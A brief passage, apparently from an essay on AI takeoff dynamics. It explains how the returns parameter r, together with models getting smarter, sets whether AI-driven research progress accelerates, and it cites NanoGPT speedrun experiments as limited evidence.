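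A long series of jumps can have the same effect on a takeoff as a steeper slope. Suppose r is 0.7, labour is the only input, and each doubling of efficiency quadruples effective labour because the AI also gets smarter. The strength of the loop is then 1.4, so progress accelerates even though the slope has not changed. If AI stops getting smarter and efficiency only adds more copies, the strength falls to 0.7 and progress slows. If the curve were steeper, with an r of 1.4, progress would keep accelerating even after AI stopped getting smarter.

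There is little evidence on which of these to expect. In Prime Intellect's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, stronger models ran better experiments but mostly found the same winning ideas as weaker ones. That looks more like faster movement along the same curve than a change in its slope, though none of those models was a superhuman researcher.
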